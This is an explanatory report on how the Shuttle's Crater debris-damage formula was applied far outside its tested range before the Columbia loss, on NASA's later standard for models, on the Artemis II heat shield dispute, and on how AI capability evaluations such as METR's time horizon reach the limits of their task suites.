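# Columbia's Crater model and the use of AI safety evaluations beyond their tested range

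## What Crater was tested on and what it predicted for Columbia, 1966 to January 2003

Crater was a formula that Boeing engineers used to predict how deeply debris would cut into the Space Shuttle's heat shield tiles. People remember it for a calculation made in January 2003, when engineers applied it to a block of insulating foam that had hit the Shuttle *Columbia* during launch. The block was about 400 times larger than the pieces used in the formula's tests. Crater predicted deep damage, but the engineers discounted the result because the formula had a record of overpredicting. *Columbia* broke up on re-entry on February 1, killing all seven crew members. AI safety evaluations now also raise the question of how far to trust a tool beyond the conditions in which it has been checked.

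### Foam, tiles and the wing's leading edge

The orbiter, the winged part of the Shuttle, rode to space on the side of a large external tank of liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. Foam on the outside of the tank kept the propellants cold and stopped ice from forming. Machines sprayed most of it on in a layer an inch or two thick, but workers built up thicker pieces by hand around certain fittings, including the bipod, which attached the front of the orbiter to the tank.

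Silica tiles, most about six inches square, covered the orbiter's underside. Each tile had a light, fragile body with a thin glassy coating, and a felt pad lay between the tile and the orbiter's aluminium skin. The front edge of each wing had panels of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), a much harder material.

About 82 seconds after *Columbia* launched on mission STS-107 on January 16, 2003, a piece of foam from the left side of the bipod struck the shuttle's left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced the accident to that strike. The foam breached the heat shield near the lower half of RCC panel 8, and on re-entry superheated air entered the breach and melted the wing's aluminium structure. Nobody knew this during the flight. Launch film showed a hit on the underside of the wing near the leading edge, but no camera had a clear view of the point of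 impact.

### An equation for metal, refitted to tile

Crater's ancestor had nothing to do with foam. In March 1966, during the Apollo program, Allen Richardson and A. H. McHugh of North American Aviation produced an equation for the depth to which micrometeoroids penetrate metal. They obtained it by multiple regression, that is, by fitting a curve to test results. Between 1979 and 1985 engineers modified the equation for the tiles on the orbiter's underside. The Board printed the result. With its factors in a different order, which changes nothing in the arithmetic, it reads:

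`p = 0.0195 × d × (L/d)^0.45 × (V − V*)^(2/3) × ρP^0.27 ÷ (ρT^(1/6) × ST^(1/4))`

- `p` is the depth of penetration
- `L` and `d` are the length and diameter of the debris
- `ρP` is the density of the debris
- `V` is the part of its speed directed at right angles into the tile
- `V*` is the speed it needs to break through the tile's coating
- `ST` and `ρT` are the compressive strength and the density of the tile
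- 0.0195 is an empirical constant

(In some copies the 0.45 looks like a multiplier. Published corrections to the Board's report confirm that it is an exponent on L/d.)

The bracket subtracts the speed needed to break the tile's coating from the speed of the debris. If the debris is slower than that threshold, the equation predicts no penetration. If it is faster, the depth grows with the two-thirds power of the difference. Doubling both size terms, L and d, doubles the depth. The equation has no term for the joints between tiles or for the "densified" layer at the bottom of each tile, which is much stronger than the rest. Because the equation is a fit to data, no physical law guarantees that it will hold for debris unlike the debris in the data.

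### Small pieces, single tiles

The tests in the Board's account were preliminary ice drops in 1978 and shots with sprayed-on foam in 1979 and 1999. The projectiles were small, with a maximum volume of 3 cubic inches, and every target was a single tile rather than a group of tiles as on the orbiter.

Rand and Norton's *Effects of Soft Foam Insulation Impact*, a report from the early series, describes tests at Texas A&M University in which air guns with barrels 3/8 inch to 2 inches wide fired foam and rubber. The projectiles weighed from a few hundredths of a gram to a few grams. The 2-inch foam cylinders, at roughly 6 cubic inches, were a little over the Board's figure. Plain Styrofoam began to damage a tile's coating at 500 feet per second, and the same foam with a fire-retardant skin did so at 200. The projectiles hit at 60 to 90 degrees to the surface, far steeper than the glancing blow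 on *Columbia*.

In 1999 Southwest Research Institute, a contract laboratory in Texas, fired small pieces of tank foam, including one-inch cubes, at single tiles over a range of speeds and angles. In its later analysis, published as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003), the institute found that whether damage occurs depends on the foam's speed at right angles to the tile. It calculated that the tile starts to crush at about 224 feet per second.

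The Board's report says nobody tested anything larger because nobody believed such debris could ever hit the orbiter, but this is hard to reconcile with Rand and Norton's contractor report for NASA from the early tests. Its introduction gives the expected weight of fragments from the tank as 0.1 to 2.5 pounds. At 2.4 pounds per cubic foot, the density that engineers later used for the STS-107 foam, a 2.5-pound fragment fills about 1,800 cubic inches, which is about the size of the piece that hit *Columbia*.

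The Board documented that large pieces of foam had also come off in flight. In 1983, the Shuttle's seventh mission lost a 19-by-12-inch section of bipod foam. In 1992, a piece about 26 by 10 inches broke away on STS-50, and inspectors found a gouge in the tiles 9 inches long, 4.5 inches wide and half an inch deep. The 1999 tests still used small pieces. In October 2002, two Shuttle flights before *Columbia*'s last, a 240-cubic-inch corner of the bipod foam fell off and hit one of the booster rockets.

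### What "conservative" meant

Within its tested range, Crater consistently predicted more damage than the tests produced. Engineers call such a tool conservative, meaning that its errors fall on the safe side. In one of the 1999 shots, a one-inch foam cube that struck at 800 feet per second and 30 degrees left a crater a quarter of an inch deep. The formula, with the coating threshold that Boeing listed for pieces of that volume, gives about 0.4 inches. (This calculation is an illustration and comes from neither Boeing nor the Board.) Parker, Chao and colleagues (2003), the Boeing analysts who briefed on the *Columbia* strike during the flight, reported in *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* that Crater predicted damage even for some test conditions in which the tiles had shown none.

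This tendency to exaggerate damage suited Crater's ordinary job, which was to help engineers judge on launch days whether ice falling from the tank could hurt the tiles. If Crater predicted no damage, the launch team had good reason to relax. When it predicted serious damage, engineers could infer only that the true figure was probably lower. They needed tests under similar conditions to learn how much lower, and for *Columbia* there were none. Crater had been shown to be "conservative" only with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the Board wrote that outside its validated limits its precision "is unknown".

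### The limits and the inputs

The Board's report sets Crater's limits beside the values for STS-107 in two tables, which combine as follows.

| Quantity | Tested or permitted range | STS-107 | Within range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-to-diameter ratio | 1 to 20 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Foam density | 1 to 3 lb per cubic foot | 2.4 | Yes |
| Speed | up to 810 ft/s | about 700 | Yes |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches | No |
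| Length | up to 1 inch (some test pieces 3 inches) | about 20 inches | No |
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches | No |
| Tile type | LI-900 | LI-900 and the denser LI-2200 | LI-2200 no |

An engineer who checked only the terms in the equation that have stated limits would find just the diameter out of bounds, by a factor of three. Volume, which is not in the equation, was out of bounds by a factor of hundreds.

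Sources give that factor as either 400 or 640, depending on which estimate of the debris's size they use. Boeing's analysts estimated from the launch film that the debris measured either 20 by 20 by 2 inches or 20 by 16 by 6 inches. The second size is 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the volume of the largest test piece. The Board's best estimate was 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times. Parker and colleagues used both volumes in the same briefing, the larger for the tiles and the smaller, a block of 20 by 10 by 6 inches, for the RCC.

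### A worked example

This calculation is again an illustration based on the published formula, not part of Boeing's analysis. It holds speed and materials fixed, so only the dimensions matter. A test cylinder 3/8 inch across and 3 inches long has a length-to-diameter ratio (L/d) of 8. The cylinder representing the *Columbia* foam, 6 inches across and 20 inches long, has a ratio of 3.33. The term (L/d)^0.45 shrinks to about 0.67 of its value for the test cylinder, but d is 16 times larger, so the predicted penetration is about 11 times deeper. If the formula predicts a quarter of an inch for the small cylinder, it predicts about 2.7 inches for the large one, which is as thick as many of the tiles.

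Speed is harder to judge because its effect depends on the angle of impact. The analysts estimated that the foam struck at roughly 750 feet per second and at an angle of less than 20 degrees. The part of that speed directed into the tile is 750 times the sine of the angle, which is about 257 feet per second at 20 degrees and 194 at 15. Tests with 3-cubic-inch pieces had put the threshold for penetrating the tile's coating at about 200 feet per second. With that threshold, the foam would penetrate at 20 degrees but not at 15.

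The threshold, however, seemed to depend on size. In the test figures that Parker and colleagues listed, it fell from 542 feet per second for pieces of 0.11 cubic inches to 208 for pieces of 3 cubic inches. They extended the trend to 1,920 cubic inches and got 33 feet per second. The deepest strike in their briefing was at 720 feet per second and 13 degrees, which gives a speed of 162 feet per second perpendicular to the tile. For that strike, the formula predicts no penetration if the threshold is 208 and about 4 inches if it is 33. Their briefing gave 4.7 inches, which the formula yields only if the threshold is zero, as though the tile had no coating. Nobody had measured the threshold for large foam, and changing it could move the prediction from an intact tile to a hole deeper than the tile.

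### The tile result and the reasons for discounting it

A Boeing engineer ran Crater over the weekend of January 18 and 19. He was formally trained and certified to use it, but the Board found that he had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it for this piece of foam. He did not consult the more experienced analysts at Boeing's plant in Huntington Beach, California, who had performed or overseen all such work until that month, when Boeing finished moving it to Houston. STS-107 was the first mission without their direct involvement. At a press conference recorded in SpaceRef's *CAIB Press Conference Transcript 8 April 2003 (Part 3)* (2003), Sally Ride, a former astronaut who sat on the Board, said that people were generally unfamiliar with Crater and that it had not really been used to make decisions during a flight. Crater was quick, and Boeing and NASA had not approved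 more general computer codes for impacts for this use because matching their results to test data takes time.

Parker and colleagues tabulated Crater's predictions for nine combinations of location and tile type. In six of them, the predicted depth exceeded the thickness of the tile. The worst was 4.7 inches, in a tile 2.6 to 2.8 inches thick. The longest predicted gouges were more than 30 inches long and crossed several tiles. Taken at face value, these predictions meant that bare aluminium would be exposed on re-entry and might burn through.

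Crater predicted a hole through the tile, although short accounts of the accident often say it showed the strike was safe. The Debris Assessment Team, the NASA and contractor engineers who analysed the strike during the flight, discounted this prediction for two reasons, according to the Board. Calibration tests with small projectiles had shown that Crater overpredicts damage, and the formula does not account for the densified layer at the bottom of the tile, which the team expected to stop the foam. The engineers assumed that Crater would also overpredict for the foam block, which was hundreds of times larger than any projectile in those tests. The Board criticised them for assuming this "without theoretical or experimental validation".

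They had one piece of evidence about large foam, the STS-50 gouge of 1992. Using an estimated impact angle of 3.2 degrees and the threshold of 33 feet per second, Parker and colleagues calculated a depth of 0.53 inches for that flight, close to the half inch that inspectors had measured. The same settings gave 1.6 inches if the angle was two degrees steeper, and 3.4 inches for *Columbia* at 10 degrees. A single case with an estimated angle cannot validate a formula, but the version of Crater that matched the best available example of a large foam strike still predicted damage deeper than most of the tiles in question.

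The team's conclusion about the tiles may still have been right. During the investigation, engineers fired foam five times at a tiled landing-gear door, at angles of 5 to 13 degrees and speeds above 700 feet per second. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's appendix reports that the damage never went beyond small gouges that started at the edges of tiles. So Crater probably did overpredict damage by a wide margin for large foam at shallow angles. Nobody could have known that in January 2003, and the same reasoning failed for the part of the wing that the foam had hit.

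### The RCC result

Crater did not apply to the RCC panels on the leading edge, so the team used a similar formula that engineers had calibrated in 1984 with ice cylinders 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long. According to the Board, the formula was meant to help designers choose how thick the panels should be, and its test data were as limited as Crater's.

This formula also predicted penetration. For a strike at 720 feet per second, Parker and colleagues listed damage 0.23 inches deep at 15 degrees, 0.28 at 20 and 0.33 at 25. A panel was nominally 0.233 inches thick, so the formula predicted that strikes steeper than about 15 degrees would go through. A separate study of the debris's possible paths had produced fifteen strike regions and angles. Only one scenario had the foam hitting the RCC, at 21 degrees. The listed figures imply that damage at that angle would be about a quarter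 deeper than the panel's thickness.

The team used judgement to close that gap. They reasoned that foam is less dense and softer than ice, so a panel that could withstand ice at 15 degrees could withstand foam at 21. No test data on foam hitting RCC existed to support this. They didn't account for size either. A 1,200-cubic-inch block of foam weighs about 1.7 pounds, more than twenty times as much as one of the ice cylinders from 1984. The team may also have counted foam's low density twice, since their table already gives the debris density as 2.4 pounds per cubic foot, the figure for foam.

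The Board found that some engineers were uncomfortable with the extrapolation, but nobody ran another analysis of the RCC, and the team turned to the tiles. The team wanted photographs of the wing in orbit to narrow down where the foam had struck, but never got them. In July 2003, investigators fired a block of foam at an RCC panel of the kind that had failed, and it knocked a large hole in the panel's face.

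## How the result was reported, and the tests and rules that followed, 2003 to 2026

The managers who would receive the Crater result had formed a view of the foam strike before anyone analysed it. The Board's chronology of the flight, republished by Spaceflight Now, dates this to Friday, January 17, the day after launch. That afternoon Ralph Roe, head of the Shuttle's vehicle engineering office, met Bill Reeves of United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran Shuttle operations. According to the log entry that followed, there was "low concern", and the toughness of the RCC was one of the main reasons. Any work was to wait until after the weekend, but Boeing's analysts worked through the weekend anyway.

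This view was hard to challenge because officials had already classed foam as an accepted risk. They had done so before STS-113, the flight between the foam loss of October 2002 and *Columbia*'s launch, when they reviewed that loss. Engineers who now called foam a danger to the flight would be contradicting a review many of them had taken part in. On January 21 Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, asked for the reasoning behind the decision to keep flying. She added that the strike was not really a factor during the flight, because there was not much anyone could do about it.

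### Three requests for photographs

Crater's estimate depended heavily on where the foam had struck and at what angle, and the launch film showed neither clearly. Military photographs of the wing in orbit might have shown whether it was damaged. NASA and contractor staff asked for them three times.

Bob Page, who chaired the group that reviewed launch film, made the first request for images on January 17, to Wayne Hale, a Shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center. Page's group had never seen such a large piece of debris hit the orbiter so late in the ascent. On January 21 Bob White, a United Space Alliance manager, called Lambert Austin, who headed Shuttle systems integration, because White's employees on the Debris Assessment Team wanted images. The same day the team spent two hours on the Crater results and then assigned its NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, to request images too. Rocha e-mailed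 a manager in the engineering directorate at Johnson Space Center. His request went outside the mission's chain of command, and Shuttle managers later treated it as something engineers would like rather than something the flight needed.

Hale and Austin contacted the Defense Department, which began planning for the pictures on the morning of January 22. When Austin told Ham, she asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images, and none did. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham was concerned that turning the orbiter for the cameras would interrupt the mission's experiments, and according to notes from the time, she said nothing could be done about any damage the pictures revealed. Managers also doubted that the pictures would be sharp enough. According to the Board, nobody in the mission's chain of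 command had the security clearance to know what the cameras could do, and nobody at NASA or its contractors tried to find out. At the Board's request, NASA later studied whether the shuttle *Atlantis* could have rescued the crew, and judged that a rescue would have been difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early enough.

The team took the cancellation as a refusal of its request, although Ham had been responding mainly to Hale's and Austin's calls. A United Space Alliance manager told Pam Madera, the team's other co-chair, that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. To justify asking for images, they needed a firm prediction of danger, which they could not make reliably without the images. The Board observed that this reversed the usual burden of proof, since engineers normally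 have to show that a flight is safe.

Crater had predicted holes deeper than the tiles, which would have given a manager who took the prediction at face value a strong reason to photograph the wing. But the engineers had already discounted it as conservative, so they had only their uncertainty to offer as a reason for requesting images. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal of images "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. On January 23 the team considered adding a slide about the images to its briefing but decided against it. Six days later a senior NASA official accepted a Defense Department offer of pictures, but only at low priority because the Mission Management Team had already found no threat to the flight, and the military took none.

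### The briefing of January 24

At 7 a.m. on January 24, the team briefed Don McCormack, who managed the Mission Evaluation Room, the engineering support group for the flight. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. One of Boeing's slides was titled *Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration*.

The first point under that title was that Crater had significantly overpredicted penetration of the tile's coating in tests. The points further down were less comforting. Foam with enough mass and speed could break through the coating and then do significant damage, and small changes in energy made a large difference. The last two lines described the flight condition as "significantly outside of test database" and gave the volumes, 1,920 cubic inches for the foam ramp and 3 for the test pieces.

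The slide's title was accurate about the tests, but it applied to *Columbia* only if Crater also overpredicted the damage from a piece of foam 640 times larger than those tested. Nothing on the slide suggested that it did. A reader who started with the last two lines could reasonably have concluded that the test data offered no guidance about this strike.

Edward Tufte, a Yale professor who studies how people present evidence, made this criticism in an analysis that the Board included in its report. He suggested retitling the slide "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models". He also objected to its six levels of headings and bullets for eleven short sentences, and to its use of "significant" and "significantly". These words appear five times, with meanings that range from a detectable difference in a test to fatal damage. The Board agreed that a senior manager could read the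 slide without realising that it concerned a threat to life. It criticised NASA more broadly for using slides in place of technical papers.

Don Norman, a design researcher, replied to Tufte that slide software was not at fault. He thought the presenters had put the size difference at the bottom of the slide because they had not recognised it as crucial. The record of the briefing partly supports both men. The engineers told McCormack that they were using Crater on debris far larger than anything in Boeing's database, and they stressed their uncertainty about where the foam had hit, so the layout did not hide the problem from the people in the room. But the engineers still concluded that their analysis showed no threat to the flight, and some who attended thought that managers heard the conclusion and paid little attention to the doubts.

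The charts did not reach the Mission Management Team. At 8 a.m. McCormack summarised the briefing aloud for the team, as the meeting's third topic. Earlier in the meeting another official had reported telling *Columbia*'s crew there were "no concerns" about the strike. McCormack described Crater as the engineers' official tool for judging the size of the damage. He said there could be significant tile damage, perhaps the loss of an entire tile, but that the thermal analysis did not indicate a burn-through. He saw no issue if the foam had hit the RCC. Ham asked whether this meant only repairs after landing, and McCormack agreed.

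McCormack mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but he meant uncertainty about three of the formula's inputs: the size of the debris, where it hit and the angle. He left out the uncertainty about the formula itself, including that the debris was hundreds of times larger than the test pieces and that the engineers had used their judgement to set aside Crater's prediction of penetration deeper than the tile. He also left out that the formula for the RCC had predicted penetration too, and that the team still wanted photographs. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes did not mention the strike.

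The Board held managers partly responsible for this. They could have asked how the answer would change under other assumptions, and engineers had routine methods for giving a result with a range of uncertainty. Three days later McCormack told Ham that the team had finished its remaining work and still saw no threat to the flight.

### The foam tests of June and July 2003

The belief that foam could not seriously damage RCC persisted for some months after the accident. To test it, investigators at Southwest Research Institute used a gas gun to fire foam blocks weighing about 1.7 pounds at full-size leading-edge panels from other orbiters.

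In June they hit panel 6. The foam cracked the panel and its supporting rib, leaving a crack about 5.5 inches long, but did not make a hole. On July 7 they fired at panel 8, where the wreckage and sensor data placed *Columbia*'s breach. They also chose a different point of impact and rotated the block by 30 degrees. The foam struck at about 777 feet per second and punched a hole about 16 inches across.

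The July test showed that a block of foam of about the right size, at about the right speed, could break a hole in a leading-edge panel. The investigators could not use it to measure the hole in *Columbia*'s wing, because nobody knew exactly where the foam had struck or how it was oriented. Such details matter a lot, since the June and July impacts were at similar speeds, yet the first produced a crack and the second a hole wide enough to put one's head through.

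The July test also did not validate the formula for the RCC. The formula had predicted that the foam would go through the panel, and in July it did. But the formula calculates the depth of a pit in the panel's surface, not how a panel bends and breaks apart under a large, soft block, so one correct prediction is weak evidence that the next would be correct.

The Board found that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate for evaluating debris damage to the heat shield before launch, after launch or in orbit (F3.8-6). It told NASA to develop, validate and maintain physics-based computer models of such damage (R3.8-2). A physics-based model calculates how materials deform and break, which gives engineers better grounds for using it on debris of a new size. The calculation still depends on measured material properties and assumptions about how materials fail, so the Board also asked for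 validation. It also wanted NASA to set damage thresholds that would trigger action, such as an inspection in orbit. With such a threshold in force, the Debris Assessment Team would not have had to argue for a "mandatory need".

### NASA's standard for models

A NASA team led by Al Diaz, then director of the Goddard Space Flight Center, examined which of the Board's lessons applied to the whole agency. Its report, *A Renewed Commitment to Excellence* (2004), listed a standard for models and simulations as its fourth action. NASA issued an interim standard in December 2006 and the first full version, NASA-STD-7009, in July 2008. The current version, revision B of NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), contains 43 requirements.

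The standard distinguishes two boundaries that the *Columbia* engineers had no agreed words for. A model's limits are the widest bounds within which it functions and produces results. Its "domain of validation", which this report calls the validated range, is the region of inputs where those results compare well with measurements. Crater's equation returns a depth for foam of any size, so it could produce a result even when the inputs were far outside the domain of validation. Developers must record both boundaries and the model's permissible uses, and users must compare each proposed use with the permitted ones.

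The standard allows extrapolation, but engineers who use a model outside its permissible uses or its domain of validation must attach a warning to the results. The warning must include the type of limit they exceeded, by how much, and the effect on the results.

Further rules cover what decision-makers must be told. Reports to them must explicitly warn of any violated assumptions or limits and give at least a rough estimate of the effect. They must describe the uncertainty in numbers or words, or state clearly that no estimate is available. They must also include the qualifications of the people who built and ran the model, the risks of relying on the results, and a credibility assessment. For this assessment, engineers grade factors such as the model's validation, the origin of its inputs and the robustness of its results, and report any gap between each grade and a threshold set in advance.

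The table applies these rules to the Crater result for the tiles. It is an illustration, since the standard did not exist in 2003.

| What NASA now requires | What a report on the Crater result would have contained |
|---|---|
| Domain of validation | Debris of up to 3 cubic inches, fired at single tiles |
| Type and extent of limit exceeded | Debris volume, by a factor of 640 on the team's estimate |
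| Effect on the results | Unknown: no test shows whether Crater overpredicts at this size |
| Uncertainty | No reliable estimate; the answer runs from no penetration to a hole through the tile, depending on an unmeasured coating threshold |
| Analyst's qualifications | Trained and certified, but had used Crater only twice before |
| Credibility of the validation | No comparable tests; one earlier flight with a large foam strike, at an estimated angle |

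The last two lines of Boeing's slide already gave two of the three parts of this warning, the type of limit and the extent of the excess. The slide did not give the third part, the effect on the results, and its title claimed conservatism instead. An engineer required to state the effect of a 640-fold excess in volume would have had no data to support the word "conservative".

The reporting rules would also have applied to what McCormack told the Mission Management Team, and might have helped most there. Because they require the warning to be reported with the number, it would have been less likely to be left out between the 7 a.m. briefing and the 8 a.m. one.

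Even so, the standard mostly requires people to disclose weaknesses. NASA sets no minimum grade for credibility, so engineers only have to determine the grades and report them, and managers may still accept the risk. The standard recommends, but does not require, that reports include dissenting technical opinions. It binds a program only if the program adopts it in its own directives. During Columbia's flight, the standard would have given Ham a written statement that nobody knew how accurate the prediction was, but it would not have required her to order photographs.

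### The Artemis II heat shield

In early 2026 Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield specialist who flew on the first Shuttle mission after the *Columbia* accident, accused NASA of repeating the Crater mistake. He objected to its plan to send four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II. The uncrewed Artemis I capsule had returned from the Moon in 2022 with chunks missing from its heat shield. The shield is made of Avcoat, which is designed to char and wear away but not to come off in pieces. New Space Economy's *NASA's Post Artemis II Mission Assessment* (2026) reports that in December 2024 NASA attributed the loss to gas trapped inside the Avcoat during a "skip" entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises and descends again.

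NASA kept the same type of shield for Artemis II and changed the re-entry path. Its case relied partly on a program called the Crack Indicator Tool. Camarda (2026) wrote in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that engineers had calibrated the tool on flat samples 4 to 6 inches across and were applying it to a curved shield 16.5 feet wide, which is 33 to 50 times as wide. He also argued that the tool, which estimates whether a crack will start, cannot predict whether cracks will grow and throw off pieces of char, as happened on Artemis I. He pointed out that how easily gas passes through Avcoat varies by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within a single block, which makes the pressure that starts a crack very hard to calculate.

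Camarda was reminded most strongly of *Columbia* when he heard engineers call the tool's answers "conservative". A model can be conservative about the loads it includes and still miss a failure caused by something it leaves out, such as vibration or moisture in the material. He wrote that another tool, which NASA used after *Columbia* to predict how damage grows in RCC, had also turned out not to be conservative.

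Camarda wrote that engineers had extrapolated Crater by a factor of 6,000 in size, but the Board's figure of 400 is the right one. The distance beyond a validated range has to be measured from its edge, which here is the largest test piece. A factor of 6,000 would mean starting from a piece of 0.2 cubic inches, the size of some of the smaller test pieces.

This report relies largely on Camarda, NASA's critic, for its account of the agency's answer. He says that the agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, opened a meeting at headquarters on January 8, 2026, by calling the decision to fly final. Program engineers then presented their tests and analysis and argued that they could bound the problem. They showed a torch test of the structure beneath the shield as evidence of a second line of defence. Camarda had been given one day to read the technical documents and had not seen the new trajectory.

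Artemis II splashed down safely on April 10. NASA reported that the heat shield had performed as expected and had lost far fewer and much smaller pieces of char than the Artemis I shield. In October, NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed this. Lausson (2026) reported in *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes* that the agency counted nine damaged areas, compared with 103 on Artemis I.

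That result counts against part of what Camarda had predicted. He expected the new trajectory to make little difference because, by his reading of NASA's data, 40 to 45 percent of the medium and large pieces had come off Artemis I during the first burst of heating, before the skip. If the new trajectory had prevented only the later losses, and the 103 areas followed the same pattern, more than 40 of them would have remained. He also thought the Artemis II shield was more likely to shed char than its predecessor because gas passed through it less easily, but it shed far less.

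His complaint about the tool is a separate matter. A tool is unvalidated if nobody has compared its predictions with measurements in the conditions at hand, and wrong if its predictions there are false. Crater's prediction for the tiles was unvalidated and probably wrong. Its prediction for the RCC was just as unvalidated, but there the foam did go through.

A safe landing does not show that the Crack Indicator Tool can predict the loss of char. The shield may have held because the tool was right, or because the new trajectory was gentle enough that the tool's errors didn't matter. NASA now has two full-size shields with very different damage, while the *Columbia* engineers never had comparable full-scale evidence for large foam. If the tool, run on both trajectories, predicts widespread cracking for Artemis I and very little for Artemis II, that would begin to validate it at full scale.

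## AI capability tests at the edge of their range, 2024 to 2026

AI developers also test on small, controlled cases and then have to make decisions about something larger. An AI safety evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside group runs to find out whether a model could cause serious harm. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and behaviour evaluations measure what it tends to do when it has a choice.

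Capability evaluations help companies decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks that describe dangerous levels of ability and the safeguards required once a model reaches them. To go without those safeguards, a company has to argue that its model is still below the dangerous level. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies two premises behind such arguments. One is that if a model does not show an ability in tests, it probably cannot use that ability to do harm. The other is that milder "precursor" abilities will show up in tests before the dangerous ones arrive.

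### The comparison with Crater, part by part

In the argument that these tests resemble Crater, the test tasks correspond to the small pieces of foam, since testers chose them partly because they are cheap to run and easy to score. The released model, doing real work with tools and instructions that its testers never tried, corresponds to the block that hit *Columbia*, and the conclusion that the model is safe to release corresponds to the damage estimate. If the real work is longer or messier than the test tasks, or the model has better tools for it, that conclusion is an extrapolation, and a good record inside the tested range does not support it.

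The comparison with Crater is loose in one respect. Crater was a formula fitted to the results of tests in which engineers fired foam at tiles. A model solving a task is an observation, like the result of one of those tests. A capability evaluation most resembles Crater when someone fits a curve to the results and uses it to make predictions.

Test results often do fail to carry over to real work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a large international group of experts call this the "evaluation gap" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or how risky it will be in practice. A recent example comes from the research group Epoch AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for an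 employee, and the six included the two models at the top of its index of benchmark scores. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models.)

### METR's time horizon

The closest parallel to Crater is the time horizon, a measure from the research nonprofit METR. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) with 170 tasks, and later enlarged the set to 228. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model on each task several times and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the human time rises. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate.

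The curve is logistic, meaning S-shaped. In a research note of March 2026, METR gave an equation that can be rearranged, without changing the arithmetic, as:

`P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)`

- `P` is the predicted chance of success
- `t` is the time the task takes a human
- `h` is the model's 50 percent time horizon
- `β` is the slope, which sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer

When `t` equals `h`, the fraction is one half. Solving for `t` gives the horizon at any success rate `p`:

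`horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)`

METR put the 50 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. With a slope of 0.6, an illustrative value that roughly matches METR's fit, the horizon is about 1.2 hours at an 80 percent success rate and about 20 seconds at 99 percent. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

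The same equation gives the model a 17 percent chance of succeeding at a task of 160 hours, or about a working month. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. Like Crater, the equation produces a number for an input of any size, and the result does not show whether the input is outside the range of the data.

The data are also sparse well before that point. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR's research note found that 80 percent of such estimates probably fall within a factor of four of the true length. Removing the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over seven, almost entirely because of a few tasks on which the model had done very well.

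Results on short tasks also affect the curve's estimates for long tasks. One experiment in the note replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. Despite the higher scores, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which moved the 50 percent point to a longer task length.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, doubt that the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty evenly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two minutes and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours,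 although both are tenfold jumps. If the relation is this uneven within the tested range, it may also change beyond it.

The growth trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. This is a problem for safety decisions, which usually depend on whether a particular model has passed a particular level.

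### A limit on the face of the chart

METR reached the edge of its task suite in March 2026, when it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated a 50 percent time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. On May 8, METR added the model to the public chart in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. It also stopped highlighting exact figures above that length.

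Boeing's analysts put Crater's limit at the bottom of a slide, and McCormack left it out of his summary for the managers. METR, by contrast, put its test's limit next to its estimate. The wording "at least 16 hours" is also more honest than a single figure would have been, because it shows that the true value could be higher.

METR computes the interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts it already has, so the interval reflects how much the estimate depends on which tasks and attempts were sampled. It does not account for how the model would perform on kinds of task that the suite lacks. Mythos Preview could therefore be capable of more than the upper figure of 55 hours suggests.

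### Which way the errors run

Within its range, Crater erred on the safe side, but capability evaluations tend to underestimate what an AI model can do. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools, too little time or the wrong instructions. Barnett and Thiergart concluded that evaluations can set a lower bound on ability but not an upper one.

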